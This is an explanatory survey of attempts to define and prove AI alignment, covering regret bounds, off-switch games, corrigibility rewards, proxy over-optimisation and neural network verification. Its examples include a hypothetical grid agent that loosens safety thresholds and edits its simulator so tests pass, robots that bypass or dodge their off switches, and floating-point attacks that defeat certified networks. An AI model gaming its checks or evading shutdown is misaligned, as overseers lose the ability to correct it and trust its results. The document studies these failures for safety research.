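Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of "aligned". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Iason Gabriel's list of five things an AI might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. If a user who is flying to a wedding gets the date wrong, an assistant that books the requested flight follows the user's instruction but not their intention to attend.

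The formal statements that researchers have considered are mostly of five kinds:

1. The system never takes an action, or never brings about a state, on a stated list.
2. The probability of a defined harm is below a stated number.
3. The system's expected result, measured by what people really value, is close to the best possible.
4. The system's goal is the one people want it to have.
5. The system is corrigible, which means that it lets people correct it and switch it off.

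### Banned actions and bounded harms

A ban is the easiest of these to write down. Großmann doubts that alignment in general can be solved, but accepts that people can specify a narrow target, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. As with "does not crash", a useless system can satisfy a ban, and a ban allows any harm that nobody thought to list.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator could think of both actions and ban them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that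 a very capable agent would have far too many other options for anyone to list in advance.

A bound on harm has the form Pr(F) ≤ δ, where F is a defined failure. Such a bound suits systems that nobody expects to be perfect, but the number of failures it allows depends on how often the system acts. If δ is one in a million for each action, and copies of the system take ten million actions a day, the bound allows an average of ten failures a day. The probability also comes from a model of the world, which may be wrong.

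### Doing nearly as well as possible

A more ambitious theorem would compare the system with the best possible one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy on average:

regret = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the system's policy)

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy wants to prove alignment through regret bounds, which are theorems that limit regret. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of this programme, Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI would only start from those beliefs and would update them as it gathered evidence, so it would not be limited to what the user knows.

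Irreversible mistakes make regret bounds hard to prove. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns a reward of 1 every time, but taking b even once leaves the agent with 0 forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by trying an action that might leave it with 0 forever, so no algorithm does well in both.

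Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand a decision to an advisor when it isn't sure an action is safe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is then at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is close to 1 for an agent that plans far ahead. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound halves. The theorem assumes that the agent has the right reward function and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The advisor must never make an irreversible mistake, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The constant grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, and a list of a million multiplies it by more than a billion.

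A small regret does not rule out a disaster, because regret is an average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a regret of 0.01 is compatible with a 1% chance of losing everything. The 2019 theorem also assumes the agent has the right reward function, so it does not address how an AI would learn what people value. The 2023 overview sketches how an AI might infer one user's utility function from that user's behaviour, and leaves the case of groups of people as "an exercise to the reader".

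Kosoy compares a proof of alignment to one in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

### The goal a system holds

A system might behave well in every test because it wants what people want, or because it wants something else and behaving well is useful for now. A theorem about its goal would distinguish these cases, but someone would first have to define what it means for a program to have a goal. The obvious definition, that a system has goal U whenever its behaviour maximises U, is too broad because it gives every system the goal of behaving exactly as it does. Helpful systems, harmful systems and even rocks all satisfy it, for different U.

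Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that this makes it essentially impossible to work out a system's goal from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, and suggests in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a goal should count only if it is much simpler to describe than the behaviour it explains. "Do exactly what this program does" takes about as long to write as the program itself, so it wouldn't count. This requirement seems sensible, but the theory is at an early stage. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

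Even a good definition of alignment would leave out competence. A system with exactly the right goal can still do great harm if it has false beliefs about the world.

### The off-switch game

Corrigibility is a less demanding requirement than any requirement about values, because the system doesn't need to know what people want as long as it lets them intervene. It may still be hard to obtain. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that under certain conditions a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

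The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

- It can bypass the switch and act, which is worth E[U], the average value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the result is whichever of U and 0 is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

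The theorem is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The proof starts from the fact that max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 for every value of U. Averaging over the possible values of U preserves both inequalities, so waiting is worth at least as much as either acting or switching off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Whenever U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly best.

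The theorem assumes that the game lasts one round, that the robot loses nothing by waiting and that the human always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

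### A robot that is certain and wrong

Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that U is +10, and the robot expects the human to choose wrongly 30% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 10 and that waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it bypasses the switch. If the action is really worth −20, people lose 20, which is the kind of loss the switch was installed to prevent. The theorem still holds because it applies only to rational humans, but for the same reason it gives no protection when the human makes mistakes.

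The robot's false certainty matters more here than the human's mistakes. Take the earlier robot, which gives U a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −20, and pair it with the same human. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8

which is still better than acting or switching off. This robot would go on deferring until the human erred about 43% of the time, while the certain robot stops deferring if the human errs at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies a wider range of beliefs and human errors, and likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

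Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used this weakness to argue against relying on such theorems at all. In his example, the human errs less than 1% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A robot with the error always assigns the risky action a value of at least 2, so it chooses that action whatever the human recommends. People therefore lose 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to give using the robot a negative expected value. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

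Carey then considers a robot whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else. The payoff is 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can, and the losses then return.

Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". They assume that the design is correct, but people want an off switch in case it isn't. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The system would also need a reason to keep the module, and Carey doesn't know how to provide one reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the robot's model for future work.

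### A robot that knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption while keeping a perfectly rational human and a robot with correct beliefs. In their example an assistant has code for deleting files from a computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

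| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human should then refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best plan, the assistant waits when the code is modern but runs legacy code without asking, so it bypasses the human half the time. The human still agrees only on version 2.0, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

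Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often. Deferring is guaranteed to be at least as good as not deferring only when the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes an indirect argument for corrigibility in Kosoy's programme: an AI that seized control of its off switch would score badly on its objective, so a proof that it scores well would also show that it is corrigible. The author is sceptical, and the file-deletion game supports the doubt, because the assistant with no regret is the one that runs legacy code without asking. Anyone who wants both high value and reliable deference has to require both, and sometimes has to give up some of one to get the other.

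### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference the largest part of the agent's reward instead of trying to derive it from uncertainty. Nayebi starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and others proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't press the button itself, creates only agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise does its task.

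Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

- U₁, deference, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- U₂, switch access, penalises any change in the chance that a shutdown would work.
- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, penalises actions that change what the agent could still achieve for a range of other goals.
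- U₅, usefulness, is the ordinary reward for the task, between −B and B.

Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure to defer. The robot in the earlier example is certain an action is worth +10 and expects the human to refuse it by mistake 30% of the time. If it waits, it loses 3 points of usefulness, or 3α₅. If it acts without approval, it loses 2α₁, which is more than 20α₅ under Nayebi's conditions if B is 10. The robot therefore waits, even though it is wrong about the action.

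His first theorem is that in a single round, an agent that maximises this sum exactly will defer, leave the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible changes. This follows closely from the design, since the sum rewards waiting most. The theorem's main contribution is to show how large the gaps between the weights must be. But in the file-deletion game, waiting means this agent would earn 1 instead of 7/4.

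The second theorem allows for errors. Let ε combine the error in the learned scores with the error in the agent's planning, and let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be safety margins that depend on the weights. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε

For example, if every margin is 10 and ε is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%. This theorem has the form Pr(F) ≤ δ, where the harm F is defined as a failure of corrigibility.

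The theorem assumes that the learned total is close to the true one in every possible situation. Nayebi's abstract refers to a small mean-squared error, a weaker condition because a small average error allows a large error in a rare case. If the deference score has the wrong sign in one unusual situation, the agent may bypass its switch there, as Carey's faulty robot does. Nayebi has still made progress on Carey's problem, because designers need to get only deference right, not all human preferences. But he proposes to estimate deference with a signal from a language model, which is very different from the small verified module that Carey wanted.

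A third theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, which Nayebi assumes inherit the same five scores. Its conditions are so strict that it says little about real systems. Let γ be how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Nayebi requires each margin to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. The theorem covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds and exceeds 400 million for ten rounds.

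Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't ensure that people benefit from the agent. An agent can meet the requirements and still do harm on average, for instance because people approve harmful actions. In a single round, people do benefit if the errors are small enough and the human is vigilant, which means switching the agent off whenever its action looks worse than a shutdown. Over many rounds, his guarantee of benefit requires g ≥ B, where g is the worst expected usefulness in any safe round. Since no round can be worth more than B, this holds only if every safe round is as useful as possible, and his formula then allows no error.

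Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), proved that a safety layer makes an agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but warned that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break it.

### Why strong optimisation makes omissions worse

A weak system with an incomplete objective often does something reasonable, because it never gets far enough to exploit the gap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about what happens when a robot optimises such an objective completely. They assume that:

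- people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better;
- resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another;
- the robot's objective, the proxy, increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one;
- the robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go;
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people.

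Then the robot will reduce human utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In any state that people would accept, the robot can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards, so no acceptable state maximizes the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first two and lowers the others, the total climbs to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being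 reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. Designers who tested the system only before the total peaked would have seen steady improvement.

The loss is small here because no attribute falls below zero. The theorem's extreme conclusion holds only if some attribute can become very bad. That is plausible for a community's well-being but less so for the diversity of a list of videos.

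The conclusion also fails if the robot stops early or keeps every omitted attribute at its original level, but the second requires controlling attributes that nobody has told the robot about. Another remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and doesn't waste resources. The robot must also allow the updates, so this remedy depends on corrigibility.

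An objective can cause similar trouble by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a final goal worth M and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching it. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever, so it never pursues the goal.

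Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe, if the objective judges only outcomes. They prove a minimum, in bits:

information needed ≥ D / p

p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose p is one in a million, a score of 0.5 counts as safe, and pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is too small to be an obstacle.

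Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number, because they think that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of safe outcomes to choose from, since most would turn out to be unattainable. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others too. In a second version of the theorem, they sort outcomes into groups of equal value and argue that the agent would still need a huge number of safe groups. But picking one group out of a trillion takes only 40 bits, so a list of a billion groups would fit in 5 gigabytes. The theorem supports their warning only to the extent that human values have very little structure.

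They also prove that limiting optimisation can make an imperfect objective useful. Under a mild condition, some combination of an objective and a limit on how hard the agent optimises will do better than an agent with no information, however little information the designers can supply.

### Whether anyone can fix values in advance

All these results about omissions assume that there is a true utility function for the proxy to miss. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that any fixed formal object could play this role, and gives three reasons:

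- Data about what people choose does not settle what they ought to choose. Someone may pick an option out of conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so it would misrepresent them.
- A capable AI changes the world for which people wrote its values. If an assistant must obtain consent, and users come to trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused, "consent" no longer protects what it used to.

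Spizzirri argues that the usual answers undermine one another. For example, a designer might respond to Berlin by giving the AI several objectives, but the AI must still choose one action. To choose, it has to weight the objectives, and data about people's choices cannot show which weights are right. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them.

Kosoy reasonably replies to the second point that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes people have more or less well-defined values. The sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble. This argument supports using a utility function as an approximation, but it is less reassuring for a system that optimises strongly, because such a system may seek out the cases where the approximation is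 worst.

Spizzirri objects to specifications that people can no longer revise, though he accepts that even these are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. This leaves room for proofs about properties narrower than values. A theorem about approved actions or a working off switch doesn't need a formula for what people want, because people decide case by case and can change their minds. Kosoy finds corrigibility an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalise, but Nayebi's definitions show that at least a simple version can be formalised.

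A narrower theorem depends more on the people who approve the agent's actions. Nayebi's agent is allowed to say only true things, but it could still get a bad plan approved by choosing which true things to mention. Asking for approval of every action also takes time. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day, the theorem protects people only if somebody understands each request well enough to refuse the bad ones.

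## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Nayebi's bound on failures of corrigibility holds only if an agent's learned scores are close to the true ones in every situation. In a modern AI system, a trained neural network would produce those scores, so someone would have to prove that the particular network meets this condition.

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on a list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, before passing the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on a large set of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can write out the whole calculation as a formula, so the system model can be almost perfect. One pass through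 a network also takes a fixed number of steps, so the obstacle to proving things about it is the amount of computation required, rather than the general limits on what anyone can prove about programs.

Nobody has an account of what the parts of a trained network are for. The proof about binary search was short because the programmer knew that low and high were supposed to enclose the key, and this became the loop invariant. No programmer chose the network's weights for a purpose, so a verifier has no invariant to start from, only the arithmetic.

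### Robustness near one example

People often use networks for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a more modest property. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies as a cat. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

score of "cat" for x > every other score for x

for every image x in which no pixel value differs from the one in x₀ by more than a small number ε. Engineers care about this because changes too small for people to notice can make an ordinary network classify an image wrongly. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

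Robustness is different from accuracy. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere, and a network can be robust around an image that it gets wrong.

There are too many possible altered images to test each one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 256-level scale, there are about 10^1465 possible images.

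### Bounding a network with intervals

Interval bound propagation covers all these images at once. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it, and works out the ranges layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and one output:

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Suppose a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y is at most 0.3. The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so relu(a − b) lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does relu(b − a). Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 0.4, so the method proves only that y is at most 0.4.

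Yet the claim is true. Since a − b and b − a are opposites, at most one of them is positive, so y is the distance between a and b, which never exceeds 0.2. The interval method cannot prove this because it tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities are related.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every network that has it. The interval method is sound but incomplete.

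Splitting the input ranges recovers the lost information. Halving each range makes four boxes. If a is between 0.5 and 0.6 and b is between 0.4 and 0.5, then b − a is never positive, so y is at most 0.2. If both are between 0.4 and 0.5, neither difference exceeds 0.1, so y is again at most 0.2. The same reasoning covers the other two boxes, which proves the claim. But halving every input range of a network with n inputs makes 2^n boxes, and some image classifiers have 150,528 inputs.

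A verifier can also carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. When t lies between −0.2 and 0.2, relu(t) is never more than t/2 + 0.1. Put t = a − b, so that b − a = −t. Then

y ≤ (t/2 + 0.1) + (−t/2 + 0.1) = 0.2

The t's cancel because the formulas preserve the relation between the two differences. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers intervals and also two kinds of shape that can record such relations, zonotopes and polyhedra. The best current verifiers combine such formulas with splitting, and split further only where the bound is still too loose.

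### Collision avoidance for aircraft

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and others used a verifier called Reluplex to check 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. A network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the options of no turn, a weak turn to either side, or a strong turn to either side. Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 neurons, each of which applies relu once.

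The researchers wrote ten properties as Hoare-style preconditions and postconditions. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could state this condition because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as a condition on pixels, which is why most proofs about image networks concern robustness.

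*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now uses 186 of these problems and allows each tool 116 seconds per problem.

### The scale of current verifiers

The competition is a good guide to what verifiers can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with networks of between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. These are some of them:

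| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in described situations |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness to changes of 1/255 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range |
| Classifiers of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness |
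| VGGNet16, a classifier of larger photographs | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That rate applies to problems chosen for a competition with time limits, many of which concern a single image. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the track, which dates from the 2022 competition.

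Proofs are hard to get even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 85% of small test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% as both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 14%. For changes of 8/255, a similar network classified about 58% correctly, and the certified share was 35%. Designers who want robustness to larger changes therefore give up a lot of accuracy.

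Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and a tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they count a wrong "proved" verdict as a success unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI model write most of it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate checker could examine.

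*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether small changes in the model's internal representation of a text could change the word it predicts next. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified that the prediction would stay the same in 40% of 50 samples. Changes of this size are small numerical disturbances, very different from rephrasing a question. The certificates also depend on a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 the method certified 54% of samples, but some of its certificates were wrong, so the researchers raised the factor to 2 and found no errors in 450 checks. Those checks don't prove that every certificate is correct, though choosing a safety factor this way may be sensible engineering.

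### Proofs with real numbers on machines that round

Many verifiers treat the network's calculation as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network's output therefore depends on the order of the additions as well as on the weights, and that order varies between processors and software libraries.

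Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use this. They took 32 images from each of two standard collections, all of which a verifier called MIPVerify had certified as robust. For each image:

1. They changed the brightness until the verifier only just certified the result.
2. They found the permitted alteration that brought the correct class closest to losing.
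3. They made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels until rounding tipped the balance.

The search for adversarial images covered five ways of running each network, for a total of 320 cases, and succeeded in 82. The verifier had ruled out any such image in all 82. The search succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used the calculation method with the largest rounding errors.

These images were at the limit of what the verifier would certify, and most certified images are further from it. But an attacker can choose the image, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the certified range of an unaltered test photograph. Certifying a slightly larger ε than necessary makes such attacks harder, but Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because nobody has proved how large the margin must be.

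Someone who supplies the network as well as the image can also design the network to behave differently on different machines. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) did this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A certificate that comes with someone else's network is therefore weaker evidence than one for a network the user trained.

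Like the proof of binary search, the proof fails here because it assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't always perform. Engineers can fix this by modeling the rounding exactly, which makes verification slower, or by restricting weights and intermediate results to coarse steps so that every machine gets the same answer. As a compromise, the 2026 competition gave full points to counterexamples that worked only if the judges allowed an output error of 0.0001. Tools that had declared the same property proved also kept their points.

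### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

Local robustness covers only the inputs near a given one. A theorem about a network's behaviour on all inputs would be more useful, but the simplest proof, which runs the network on every input, is far too long to be practical for any large system. Such a proof also doesn't explain what the network's parts do. Mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out, might supply that explanation.

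In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They sought to prove that a network answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly.

The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much as 30. They then copy the number that received the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

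This understanding makes a shorter proof possible. The researchers proved that if a network handles certain simple sequences correctly, it also handles the more varied sequences made up from them. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Further shortcuts replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst about the remainder. The results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

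| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate parts of the network as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the accuracy that each proof guarantees changes. An even shorter proof could show only that accuracy is at least 0%. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was generally tighter when the approximation was closer to what the network does, so the bound also measures how well the researchers understood the network.

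The main obstacle is that small errors add up. If an explanation leaves 10,000 unrelated errors of up to 0.01 each, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 if it cannot rule out that all the errors have the same sign. As in the interval example, the proof discards information about how the quantities are related. Gross and colleagues found that for one part of their networks the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

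People wrote these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct them automatically for larger models, using a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into simpler features. The error after each layer obeys a rule of the form

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is already above 10. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within some single layers but none for the model as a whole. The researchers expect better ways of breaking up the activity to reduce the error, but for now compact proofs of a whole model's behaviour exist only for toy networks.

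### Heuristic arguments

If proofs fail because they must assume the worst case, one alternative is a rigorous estimate that doesn't assume it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a way to make such estimates, which are weaker than proofs. It has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody shows a connection. Suppose a system causes harm only if two of its parts fail together, and each fails once in a thousand runs. If the failures are presumed independent, the estimated chance of harm is one in a million. If somebody then points out that the same rare input makes both parts fail, the estimate rises to as much as one in a thousand. A new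 argument can overturn a heuristic estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for Fermat's Last Theorem by Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam. A calculation of this type shows the method's strength and weakness. There are about N² pairs of numbers a and b between N and 2N, and n-th powers near aⁿ + bⁿ are roughly N^(n−1) apart, so the expected number of pairs for which aⁿ + bⁿ is an n-th power is around N²/N^(n−1). For n = 4 this is 1/N, which halves each time N doubles, so the expected total over all ranges is finite. For n = 3 it stays constant, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none, because cubes have a structure that the calculation leaves out.

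The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to apply such reasoning to the chance that a model does something catastrophic. Testing is a poor way to measure a one-in-a-billion chance, because the failure will probably never occur in the tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, describes a method that would follow a model's training, record structure as it appears in the weights, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

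*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that predicts the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, without running it on examples. The method tracks statistics of each layer's values, such as their average and spread, and needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. But these networks have random weights, which lack the structure that training produces.

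For trained networks, the plan depends on a conjecture that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, someone could find the reason and add it to the argument. The researcher admits that the group has no "single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The explanation might also not help a human reader. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows for an explanation as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, which only an algorithm would use. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also raises the worry that an explanation of why a model performs well may leave out scheming, in which a model behaves well to hide other aims, because scheming doesn't contribute to the performance. An ARC researcher replied there in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most of the questions.

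Even with a perfect estimator, somebody must define "catastrophe". According to the same account, the question of what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the programme.

### From robustness to honesty

Even if verifiers could handle networks of any size, honesty would be hard to state as a theorem. Verifiers today prove only relations between inputs and outputs that a computer can evaluate, such as "this score is higher than that one". A system is honest, roughly, if it does not assert what it believes to be false, so a theorem about honesty would need a formula that takes the network's weights and returns what the network believes. Researchers have not agreed on such a formula, or on one for what a network intends.

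One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how far current theorems are from the goal. It uses questions in which people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, which European law requires chatbots to disclose. A language model turns each question and several rephrasings into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in a box around those lists as the same kind of question. The theorem does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. It also does not prove that the chatbot will answer truthfully after recognising the question.

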